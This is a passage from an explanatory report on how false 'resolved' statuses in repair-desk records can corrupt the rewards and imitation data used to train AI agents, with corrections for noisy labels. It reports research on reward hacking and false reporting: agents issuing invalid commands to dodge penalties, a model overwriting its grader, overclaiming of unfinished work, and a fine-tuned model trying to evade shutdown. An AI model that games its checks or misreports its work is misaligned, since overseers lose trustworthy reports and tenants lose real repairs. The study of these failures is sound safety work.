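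The J of 0.60 is correct for the tickets in the validation sample, but it is an average over what technicians did. For an agent that closes tickets without a repair, the false positive rate is 100%, so J falls as training makes this action more common.

| Tickets the agent closes without a repair | Tickets marked "resolved" | Boilers fixed | J for the agent's tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 70% | 0.60 |
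| 25% | 85% | 52.5% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 90% | 35% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 98% | 7% | 0.01 |

J stays above zero in every row, but the agent gets worse with each row. The chance of a wrong reward now depends on what the agent does, so this does not contradict Rad and colleagues' equation. A developer who measured J once, on the technicians' tickets, would keep believing the record was informative while the share of tickets marked "resolved" rose.

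Training can reinforce the shortcut of closing a ticket without a repair only if the agent takes it in some of its attempts. An agent that first learned from the desk's old tickets may well have picked up the habit already, and Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a bad habit is most dangerous when it is common at the start of reinforcement learning.

Checking can remove the incentive to close without a repair. If the desk catches some share of these closures and scores them zero, their average reward is one minus that share. Once the desk catches more than about 19%, they earn less than genuine work. If the same checks also catch genuine attempts that failed, genuine work earns a little less too, and the threshold rises to 22%.

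Both figures are for tickets with a 70% chance of repair. The desk needs to catch only 4% of closures when the chance is 95%, but 37% when it is 40% and 49% when it is 20%. If the desk catches a quarter of closures whatever the chance of repair, the agent still gains by closing any ticket it has less than about a 61% chance of fixing, so it would learn to repair the easy boilers and abandon the hard ones. If the developer deducts 0.10 from the reward for the parts and time a genuine attempt uses, the threshold for the 70% tickets rises from 19% to 29%.

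These thresholds show when the shortcut stops increasing reward on average, but the agent may still use it after that. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when training would otherwise have levelled off early, using a correct verifier at every tenth step was enough to make this only a delay. Preventing a collapse took a correct verifier at every second step. Even then, most models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

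### The corrupted-reward problem

The general problem is older than agents built on language models. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the true reward. A *corruption function* relates the two, and it can vary from state to state. The two rewards may be equal in most states, but in a few the observed reward is high whatever the true reward is. At the repair desk, "ticket closed, nobody visited" is such a state, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 (unless the fault has cleared by itself).

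In one boat-racing game, an agent found a small lagoon where it circled, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. An agent that seeks high rewards is drawn to states where the error is in its favour, which makes such errors harder to deal with than random ones, which average out over many attempts.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the problem has no general solution. For any world with a true reward between 0 and 1 and some corruption function, there is another in which the good and bad states are swapped and the corruption function is changed so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. An agent that does well in one world does badly in the other. Any agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is therefore at least half that of the worst agent.

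A developer therefore needs to make an assumption or get more information. Everitt and colleagues considered a world where certain states are known to be safe and only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Agents that tried to allow for the corruption could still do almost as badly as possible. Feedback about a state was more promising when it came from outside that state. At the repair desk, the gas meter could supply this feedback.

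Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, extended the argument to the training of language models. They assumed a verifier that never rejects correct work, and asked when the reward rises while correctness falls. A rise in accepted attempts increases the number of correct ones if the share of errors among them stays the same, but a rise in that share reduces it. Correctness falls when the second effect is larger, as it is at the repair desk. When the agent goes from never closing a ticket without a repair to doing so a quarter of the time, the share of tickets marked "resolved" rises only from 81% to 85%, while false closures rise from 14% to 39% of the tickets marked that way.

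Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone cannot reveal this, because different true outcomes can leave identical records. The desk's tickets cannot reveal their own error rates for much the same reason. A supervisor at the desk could read the agent's log and notice that nobody went to the house, but that requires knowing what a repair involves, and the reward does not contain that knowledge. When the researchers added checks of the true outcome for some accepted answers, they could reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers at the same time.

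### Agents that gamed a success signal

Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long, multi-step jobs with a faulty verifier. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. The repair desk calculation is therefore partly an argument by analogy. The best real case comes from the company Cursor, which trains its programming agent, Composer, on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two tricks the agent learned.

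Cursor's Composer model issues commands to read files and run programs. At first, Cursor threw away any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A repair company could make the same mistake if it dropped incomplete tickets from its scoring, since an agent could then avoid low scores by leaving a field blank on every difficult job.

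The other trick was harder to recognize because it resembled good practice. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to a program, and it began asking the user questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from doing it more and more. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward. An agent at the repair desk could use the code "awaiting tenant" to avoid risky actions in the same way.

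Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because users complain when the work is bad. This is plausible when the users are programmers, who usually respond to an edit within an hour. It is less reassuring when they are tenants, who may discover a leak days later and whose complaint opens a new ticket instead of reopening the old one.

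The laboratory cases in Gupta and Joshi's survey are more extreme. In one experiment, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the verifier accepted. In a third, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded it. It did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

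Examples of cheating in earlier training can make a model more likely to cheat later. In one study from the survey, researchers first trained six models to copy worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then rewarded them for passing tests that the models could tamper with. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the copied solutions, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance levelled off instead of collapsing. At the repair desk, 15% of the tickets marked "resolved" are false closures, a larger share than the 1.2% of solutions that contained cheating in the study.

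## What an agent learns by imitating the people who wrote the records

An agent can learn to close tickets falsely before anyone rewards it for doing so. Many developers start with imitation learning and let the agent practise for a reward only later. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls the simplest kind of imitation "behaviour cloning". At the repair desk, the agent copies what the technicians and dispatchers did, so it learns their bad habits along with their skills.

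### The habit of closing early

Suppose 60% of the desk's closures in the last hour before a deadline are false, and nothing on the screen distinguishes those tickets from the rest. During training, the agent gives some probability *p* to closing the ticket without a repair. If *p* is 90%, the usual −log penalty averages 0.98. The average is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is 60%. A well-trained agent will therefore give false closures a probability of 60%, matching how often the technicians made them.

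A setting called temperature determines how the agent uses that probability. At a temperature of 1, the agent samples actions in proportion to their probabilities, so about 60% of its closures in that hour are false. At 0, it always takes the most likely action, so it closes falsely every time. Temperatures between 0 and 1 make likely actions even more likely.

The result changes if the agent can see something that predicts false closures. Suppose half of these tickets need an out-of-stock part, and technicians falsely close 90% of those. For the other half, the part is in the van and 30% of closures are false.

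| Temperature | False closures if all tickets look alike | False closures if the agent can see the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

At temperature zero, an agent that can see the stock falsely closes every out-of-stock ticket and no others. A low temperature removes bad habits that are rare in a given situation and makes the agent repeat common ones every time, so the desk's overall rate of false closures poorly predicts what the agent will do before a deadline.

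The agent may also copy good technicians badly, because it sees less than they did. A careful technician feels the radiators and looks under the boiler before closing the ticket. If the log contains only a top-up and then a closure, the agent learns to close the ticket after a top-up.

A drone experiment in *Aero-VPA* (2026) is an extreme case of learning from the wrong cue. An agent trained to imitate an expert chose the same manoeuvre as the expert on 98% of 5,000 frames held out from the expert's flights, yet it completed none of its 60 missions. The expert's commands barely changed from one frame to the next, so the agent had learned to repeat the last command. Changing the camera image or goal altered its output by only 0.01 metres per second, compared with 0.85 when the last command was changed.

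### Keeping only the successes

A developer who knows that some of the desk's work was poor may train the agent only on tickets marked "resolved". This makes the problem worse, because the 12,000 false closures rise from 12% of all 100,000 tickets to 15% of the 80,000 that remain.

The filter also removes every honest report of a failed repair, so an agent trained on the filtered tickets never sees one. Before filtering, the data contain 31,000 unfixed faults, of which technicians recorded 19,000 (61%) as unresolved. The filter removes those and leaves the other 12,000, which are all recorded as "resolved".

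Filtering works much better when the developer knows the true outcome. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an agent that runs statistical tests and learned from another model's worked examples. Its developers had made the problems, so they could discard examples that reached the wrong conclusion. They also discarded some badly formed ones, and kept 3,851 of 4,611 examples, or 83.5%. The repair desk's filter keeps almost the same proportion, but it selects examples that match what technicians wrote.

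A correct outcome does not mean that every step is worth copying. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), on agents that repair software, points out that this kind of training treats every response as something to imitate, including bad steps that happened to end in a working program. *GeoDisaster* (2026), on agents that analyse disasters, similarly argues that if a later action made up for a broken rule, copying the whole sequence teaches the agent to tolerate broken rules. Its developers replaced the faulty actions with corrected ones. At the repair desk, a technician might enter "pressure tested" without doing the test. If the boiler happened to be fine that day, even a phone call to the tenant would not reveal the false entry.

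*MemComposer* (2026) includes instructions for reviewing customer-service conversations that divide passes into genuine ones, passive ones (where the agent correctly changed nothing) and fake ones (where the result was right only by accident). A pass counts as fake if the agent told the customer it had done something it never did.

### Accurate replies that become false claims

An agent can learn to make false reports by imitating records that are all true. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) describes training an assistant on 11,244 question-and-answer pairs selected from 15,268 help-desk tickets at Purdue University's supercomputing centre. Many replies recorded what an engineer had done, such as "I've added you to the standby queue". The engineer had done it, but an assistant with no access to the queue would be making a false claim if it wrote the same sentence.

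Barezi and colleagues had a language model rewrite these replies as instructions for requesting the change. They then used text rules to remove answers that still claimed an action or reported a temporary state, such as an outage. The first set of rules missed about 3% of such answers, including "Your purchased 2TB quota has been applied". The extended rules removed 632 question-and-answer pairs, or 4.7%. None of the five systems they compared had learned from the raw replies, so the experiment does not show how often an assistant trained on them would make false claims.

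They also used a language model to remove 1,153 tickets that seemed unresolved. The model judged this from the conversation, so a fix that failed after the user stopped writing would have stayed in the data. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents* (2026) treats old conversations as even more reliable. One of its prompts labels real exchanges between customers and service staff as "ground truth" and tells the model to prefer them when other information conflicts with them.

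### A narrow lesson and a broad one

A language model could learn two lessons from repair tickets falsely marked as resolved. The narrow lesson is that people write "resolved" and a short note on repair tickets shortly before a deadline. The broad lesson is that false reports are acceptable. An agent that learned only the narrow lesson would close boiler tickets early but report honestly if the company moved it to checking invoices. An agent that learned the broad lesson might also say it had checked invoices it never opened.

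The agent could also learn a lesson between these two, which is to guess. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) argues that when training answers contain facts a model has no way of knowing, training rewards plausible answers over admissions of ignorance. Most closures used to train the repair desk's agent contain such a fact, because the ticket records that the boiler works and nothing else on the screen establishes it. The agent could learn to state outcomes without evidence from the 68,000 true closures just as well as from the 12,000 false ones.

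*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that deployed agents sometimes overclaim, meaning they report work that their own activity logs show they did not do. But those agents went through many kinds of training, so their overclaims are weak evidence about what imitation alone teaches.

### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

The evidence for the broad lesson comes from *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

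In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on wrong answers also makes it dishonest. They fine-tuned small open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and trained others on correct versions for comparison. One of their tests, MASK, compares a model's answer to a neutral question, taken as its belief, with its answer when it is given a reason to say something else. The honesty score is higher when the two answers agree more often. Training Llama 3.1 8B on wrong mathematics lowered its score on one part of MASK from 56.9 to 34.3, and training it on wrong medical advice lowered the score from 55.1 to 38.0.

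The results were mixed. After training on wrong medical advice, Qwen2.5 7B became less honest on that part of MASK, but its score on another part, about spreading disinformation, rose from 85.6 to 98.4. Training on insecure code made the same model slightly more honest on both parts.

In the experiment more relevant to a company with mostly accurate records, Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary examples. A 1% share is about 100 wrong answers. They also used a second test, DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning.

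| Wrong answers added | Llama, honesty on MASK | Llama, deception rate | Qwen, deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8 | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| 0% | 62.8 | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 1% | 50.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 2% | 43.1 | not reported | 22.8% |
| 5% | 44.2 | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 39.4 | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 33.9 | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 35.8 | 30.6% | not reported |

With 1% wrong answers added to its fine-tuning data, Llama scored 12 points lower on honesty than it did after clean fine-tuning, though still higher than the original model. The clean version is the fairer comparison, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the score. Qwen was more sensitive on MASK. With 1% wrong answers, its honesty score was a quarter lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than the clean version's.

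The deception rates are much weaker evidence. Llama's rate fell, rose, fell and rose again as the share of wrong answers grew. Qwen's rose steadily, but DeceptionBench has only about 180 questions. If the two results are treated as independent samples, chance could produce a gap as large as that between 18.9% and 26.3%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the ordinary examples with a different set, Qwen's deception rate showed no clear trend as the share of wrong answers rose from 0% to 50%.

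In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a replication with larger models, fine-tuning four open models with 27 to 235 billion parameters on the same kind of mixture. When wrong medical answers made up 1% of the mixture, dishonesty on MASK was about 30 points higher than in the original model for Qwen3-235B and about 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. Dishonesty rose further in all four models as the share increased to 50%, though cutting the share from 50% to 1% reduced it only modestly.

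These increases are relative to the original models, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself. The replication came from the same laboratory and shared several researchers, data sources and tests with the first study. It is good evidence that the effect is not limited to small models, but a flaw in the shared data or tests would affect both studies.

Other groups have found related effects with different data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a version of OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After it was fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned, though the rate varied widely across the 44 test questions.

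### Good data can hide the effect

A company's false closures will always be mixed with true ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that training on such mixtures can produce a model that behaves well until a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers like a piece of code, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. On some individual questions, more insecure code led to fewer misaligned answers.

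Another of their experiments resembles the repair desk more closely. They trained models on recipes that were all in the same style, but every fish recipe contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. False closures that cluster before deadlines could have a similar effect. An agent might pass a general honesty test and still misreport when it is given a ticket form forty minutes before a deadline.

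### Fine-tuning on agents' actions

Those experiments all trained models on answers, but an agent learns from sequences of actions. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 artificial action logs, some of which included harmful steps, such as slowing down another user's program. The model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of attempts on a test unrelated to those tasks, up from 4.6%.

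Removing the harmful steps from the logs made almost no difference (24.6%). Logs that were harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%, so about half of the increase did not come from harmful intent. Dixit suggests that the model that wrote the harmful logs left traces throughout them. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also reports that a model trained on cleaned-up logs from a teacher with a destructive habit chose destructive actions 20 percentage points more often than one trained on logs in the same format from a teacher without the habit.

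Deleting false closures from company records may still be useful. Models wrote the logs in both experiments, and nobody has shown that a technician's habits leave similar traces in the rest of a ticket. Dixit also tested one model with single prompts, and the model showed no change in two other kinds of deceptive behaviour.

The training examples in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* are the closest to a technician gaming a target. Researchers fine-tuned models on harmless examples of exploiting a flawed grading method. The models then gamed new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also tried to evade shutdown and gave violent advice. The researchers call these results preliminary and ask for tests with more realistic tasks.

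### Whether the model can tell that a closure is false

None of these experiments used false reports of completed work, and in most of them the model could recognize the fault in the text. A model that knows some medicine can tell that medical advice is wrong. But the note "Topped up, pressure 1.4 bar, resolved" reads the same whether or not the boiler leaks again. If 85% of such notes are true, it is reasonable to believe them, and the false ones contain no sign that anyone lied.

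*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this matters. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones, but they measured dishonesty under pressure, which may respond differently to the severity of errors.

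In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false version, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. The coherent story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the model usually came to believe it. The stories also differed in other ways, so belief may not be the whole explanation.

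If the effect on honesty depends on whether the agent believes the record, a false closure with a convincing note should do little to make the agent dishonest. It would be more likely to mislead the agent about boilers, by teaching it that top-ups fix leaks. The greater risk of dishonesty would come from closures the agent can see are false, such as a ticket marked "resolved" above a note reading "no heat, part on order".

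Visibly false closures could reach the levels in the medical experiments without being common. One percent of the desk's 80,000 "resolved" tickets is 800, and there would be that many if one in 15 false closures were visibly false. It is unknown whether 1% visibly false closures would have the same effect as 1% wrong medical advice.

Developers can also make false closures more visible by accident. A false ticket may look fine on its own, but if a developer joins it to data from the parts system and the technician's location, the training example shows that nobody visits the house and the agent then writes "boiler repaired". The developer could use the extra data to find and remove that example. If the example stays in, it teaches false reporting much more clearly than the original ticket did.

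Ordinary content filters are unlikely to catch either kind. The safety filter Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of each false-news dataset, although it and a second filter caught 76% to 99% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice.

### An experiment on real logs

An experiment could separate the two lessons by training copies of one model on four sets of tickets, matched for length, type of fault and team.

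| Training tickets | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Confirmed repairs only | How much fine-tuning on tickets changes the model by itself |
| Some false closures that look like real repairs | Whether hidden falsehoods make the agent less honest |
| Some false closures that the log contradicts | Whether visible falsehoods do |
| The contradicted tickets with honest statuses | Whether the cause is the false report or just the failed repair |

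The researchers would need to know what happened to each boiler, from a phone call or a gas meter. They should repeat each run several times and try several proportions of false closures, because the results for Llama and GPT-4o did not rise evenly.

To measure the narrow lesson, researchers would count false closures on new repair tickets. To measure the broad one, they would give the agent unrelated work, such as checking invoices, and compare its reports with its activity log. Only some of the prompts should look like repair tickets. Researchers should also ask the agent a neutral question about whether the work is finished, since an agent that wrongly believes it has finished is mistaken rather than dishonest. *Countdown-Code* shows how to do this on a small scale. It uses a number puzzle that a model can either solve or pass by tampering with the test, so researchers always know both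 the recorded result and the true one.

If 5% of reports were false after training on confirmed repairs, the researchers would need about 1,060 reports from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. Software can check those reports against the logs, but finding the hidden false closures takes more work. Callers checked 200 of the desk's "resolved" tickets with no repeat call and found 17 false, so finding 100 would take about 1,200 calls, or two months of one person's work. Those 100 tickets would be enough for a first test at 1%, if the researchers mix them into 10,000 ordinary examples as Hu and colleagues did.

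## Correcting the data, the labels and the reward

The repair desk's developer knows that about 12,000 of the 80,000 closures are false, but not which ones. The developer could, roughly in order of preference, replace the status with a better measurement, relabel a random subset of tickets, drop or down-weight the worst sources, correct the training with the estimated error rates, or leave the field out. Researchers have written most about correcting the training, but that correction adds no information about any particular boiler.

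### Replace the record with a better measurement

The desk's database already contains a better measurement than the status alone. After 8,000 of the closures, someone called again from the same address within two weeks, and about 6,000 of those closures were false. If the developer counts a ticket as a success only when its status is "resolved" and nobody calls again from that address within two weeks, the false positive rate falls from 38.7% to 19.4%. The false negative rate rises from 1.4% to 4.3%, because about 2,000 of the callers had a working boiler. J rises from 0.60 to 0.76. The change requires some database work and a two-week wait for each outcome.

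The new measurement also changes the rewards in reinforcement learning. Half of the false closures led to another call. If the same is true when the agent closes a ticket without a repair, its average reward for doing so falls from 1.00 to 0.50, while a genuine attempt with a 70% chance of success averages 0.73. The agent would still get a higher reward by closing a ticket without a repair when it has less than about a 40% chance of fixing the problem, so the hard jobs need a stronger check, such as the gas meter.

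All this assumes the agent cannot influence the second source. An agent that also answers the phone could log a repeat call under a different address, and the measurement would be no more reliable than the status.

Better checks can be cheap in software. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which stricter grading programs cut cheating by tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing the agents' success at the tasks. In another, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks whose tests an agent could cheat. The process cost $3.60 in total, far less than a gas meter reading for every boiler would cost.

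### Relabel a random subset

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found no remedy for wrong reference answers except checking the labels again. At 15 minutes per call, one person would need about 11 years to check all 80,000 closures, so the desk has to choose which tickets to check.

A random sample is best for measuring errors. The desk's 600 calls provide its error rates and a small trusted set for testing other corrections. But a targeted sample removes more errors. Calling the 8,000 tenants who rang again would take about 13 months and find 6,000 false closures, while 8,000 random calls to tenants with "resolved" tickets would find 1,200. In one study from the survey, a model learned from the majority vote of its own answers. Correctly labelling 20% of the problems prevented its accuracy from collapsing when researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

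If a call reveals that a ticket was closed even though the repair had failed, the desk should correct the status instead of deleting the ticket, so that an agent trained by imitation has an honest report of a failed repair to learn from. Calling only works for recent tickets, because a tenant asked about a repair from 2022 may have bought a new boiler since.

A developer can also use the trusted set to correct tickets that nobody has checked. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on a clean subset and uses its predictions to approximate the true labels elsewhere. The method compares these predictions with the recorded labels to estimate error rates, which help to correct the labels. This depends on how predictable the true outcome is. If a top-up fixes 20% of a certain type of boiler, even a perfect model cannot tell from a ticket's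 opening details whether the top-up fixed that boiler.

### Combine a small sample with all the records

Often the developer needs only an average, such as the share of faults that a new valve fixes. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small checked sample with a large set of unchecked records. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives for yes-or-no outcomes,

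true share = recorded share in all tickets − (recorded share in the sample − true share in the sample).

Suppose the desk checks 600 tickets drawn at random from all 100,000. It finds that 81% are marked "resolved" but only 70% of the boilers work, so the records are 11 points too favourable. In the whole database, 80% of tickets are marked "resolved", and subtracting 11 points gives 69%. The sample alone gives 70% because it happened to contain slightly too many "resolved" tickets.

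The 95% interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 3.7 for the sample alone. Without the unchecked records, the desk would have to make about 1,080 calls instead of 600 to get the same precision.

The main advantage over the Rogan–Gladen formula is that the developer does not have to assume stable error rates. The estimate stays unbiased even if technicians make different errors on different faults, or start making more errors this quarter, as long as the sample comes from the same tickets. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* notes that such methods require knowing each case's chance of being checked, but do not require a model of the errors.

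Very poor records can widen the interval. If technicians chose the status at random, still writing "resolved" 80% of the time, the interval would extend 4.9 points either side of the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the records' contribution by an adjustable weight. Setting the weight to zero removes the records from the estimate, so with a suitable weight the estimate is at least as precise as the one from the sample alone.

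A developer might replace the status with a model's prediction of the true outcome. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against training that model on the same checked tickets used for the correction, because the model's errors would look too small and the interval would be too narrow. Prediction-powered inference can help a developer choose between two repairs, but it cannot clean the training data because it does not identify which closures are false.

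### Search for wrong labels with software

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, tries to identify which labels are wrong. A model estimates the probability of each status for every ticket, without having trained on that ticket. To set a threshold for each status, the software takes the tickets labeled with that status and averages the probabilities the model gave it. The software flags a ticket's label as a likely error if the ticket's probability for another status exceeds the threshold for that other status. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes this basic form and several variants.

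The desk has 30,000 difficult tickets, each with a 20% true chance of repair, and 70,000 easy ones, each with a 90% chance. The thresholds are 85% for "resolved" and 38% for "unresolved". The model gives every difficult ticket a 49% chance of "unresolved", which is above the 38% threshold, so the software flags all 15,200 difficult tickets marked "resolved". About 9,300 of those are false closures and 5,900 are real repairs. The software also flags 5,200 easy tickets marked "unresolved", but only 900 of those labels are wrong.

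If the developer reversed every flagged status, the database would contain 13,000 wrong labels, as many as before. False closures would fall from 12,000 to 7,000, but 6,000 real repairs would now count as failures.

The problem is worse for slow leaks. Technicians mark 90% of top-ups "resolved", although only 5% work. With the same thresholds, the software accepts the false "resolved" labels and flags the few honest reports of failure.

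Confident learning's results on real data vary widely. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, its estimates of the error rate were 70% to 101% of the true rate, and at least 92% of the labels it flagged were wrong, according to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested it on scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which are closer to office records than photographs are. They reviewed 40,000 test labels and found that 11.8% were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. It flagged less than a quarter of the labels they had found wrong or doubtful, and the fewest of these when used with the most accurate of the 11 models.

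Confident learning was still useful for deciding which pages to inspect. When Larson and Leach ranked the pages by suspicion, 34.5% to 40.0% of the top 4,719 had a wrong or doubtful label, about three times the share in a random selection. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) likewise treats error detection as a way to prioritize manual review. It found that several methods performed poorly on real errors, whereas earlier work had mostly tested such methods on artificial ones. The desk could use the flags to choose whom to phone, but should not change a status without a call.

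### Language models that clean logs

A language model can read the notes and look things up in other tables. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial repair logs for a fleet of 210 vehicles, with errors based on a real log from a Colombian industrial group. Six models received one record at a time, without examples of errors. Each could query a list of the vehicles, a catalogue of repairs and daily odometer readings, and then had to accept the record, reject it or correct one field.

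| Record | Right response | GPT-5 | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Accept | 99.3% | 92.7–98.7% |
| Vehicle from outside the fleet | Reject | 98.7% | 94.7–100% |
| Test of the computer system, not a repair | Reject | 99.7% | 56.0–98.7% |
| Missing value | Fill in | 100% | 0.7–99.3% |
| Misspelt or invalid value | Correct | 83.7% | 21.3–86.0% |
| Wrong kind of vehicle identifier in the number-plate field | Correct | 27.7% | 0–9.3% |
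| Wrong end date | Correct | 0% | 0% |

The models did well when the error was visible in the record or a single lookup would reveal it. They failed on dates, even though the evidence was available. Dimidov and colleagues had moved the recorded end date of each repair later, so the odometer showed the vehicle back on the road before the repair had supposedly ended. To notice this, a model had to find the right vehicle and compare two timelines.

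Current models would probably do better on dates and identifiers than these 2025 models. GPT-5 cost $5.86 for 210 records, or about $2,800 for 100,000, so cost is not a serious obstacle. Mistakes on correct records may matter more, since the weakest models mishandled 7.3% of them, which would be 7,300 in every 100,000.

Even a better model would not find a false closure that looks like a true one. Suppose 1,000 tickets contain the same note, "Topped up, pressure 1.4 bar, resolved", and 150 of them are false. A cleaner that sees only the ticket gets the same input each time, so it cannot tell which ones are false. It makes 150 mistakes if it accepts them all and 850 if it rejects them all. At best, it can give each closure an 85% chance of being true. To do better, it needs other evidence, such as a repeat call, the van's location or the gas meter.

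Cleaning the data can also add falsehoods. Filling in a missing component from the description of the work is usually safe, but filling in a missing pressure reading with a typical value creates a record of a test that nobody did. The developer should keep the original value and mark every change.

### Drop or down-weight suspect sources

Dropping tickets takes little work if the developer knows where the errors are concentrated. At the desk with two teams, 23.5% of the south team's "resolved" tickets are false closures, compared with 4.4% of the north team's. Training only on the north team's tickets lowers the share of false closures from 15% to 4.4%, but uses only half of the data.

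This assumes the two teams do similar work. If the south team looks after all the blocks of flats, the agent will learn nothing about communal boilers. Dropping only the 8,000 closures followed by another call is less drastic and leaves about 8% false closures. But many of those tickets are probably for slow leaks, so the agent would see fewer of the faults it most needs to learn about. Correcting the tickets' statuses is better than dropping them if the desk has time to call.

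Reweighting keeps every ticket but gives doubtful ones less influence. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists it as one of the main ways to adjust training for wrong labels. If the developer weights each closure by its team's share of true closures, false closures' share of the total weight falls only from 15% to 14%, because weighting the south team's closures at 0.77 instead of 0.96 hardly reduces their influence.

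Gupta and Joshi cite a study that favours weighting over dropping. Researchers weighted a model's votes on mathematical answers using a checker whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Weighting improved the results in all 15 comparisons, while discarding the answers the checker rejected made them worse. Weighting will probably help the desk less, because each repair ticket has only one status, whereas the study had many answers to the same problem that could outvote the errors.

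### Correct the loss

A developer who knows the error rates can adjust the penalty, or loss, that a model receives during training. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to do this.

*Forward correction* converts the model's estimate before comparing it with the record. The model estimates the true chance of a repair, say 20%. The software converts this into the chance that the record shows a repair, which is 51% at the repair desk, and calculates the penalty by comparing the 51% with the recorded status. With enough data, the average penalty is lowest when the model's estimate of the true chance is right.

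*Backward correction* changes the penalty instead. At the repair desk, it counts each "resolved" ticket as 1.02 successes and −0.02 failures, and each "unresolved" ticket as −0.65 successes and 1.65 failures. Averaged over the technicians' errors, this gives the same penalty as the true outcomes would. The negative numbers make training unstable, because the model can reduce its penalty without limit by predicting a chance of success ever closer to zero for an "unresolved" ticket.

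Forward correction did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments, and they considered the estimated error rates the main obstacle to near-perfect results. Estimating those rates from the labels alone adds a further risk. Many estimators depend on the model's prediction for a single case, and de Juan and colleagues point out that one poor prediction can distort the whole estimate.

But forward correction can fail even with the exact error rates. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) used the true rates to train corrected models on two collections of photographs. Early in training, these models were more accurate than uncorrected ones, but their accuracy then fell to the same poor level.

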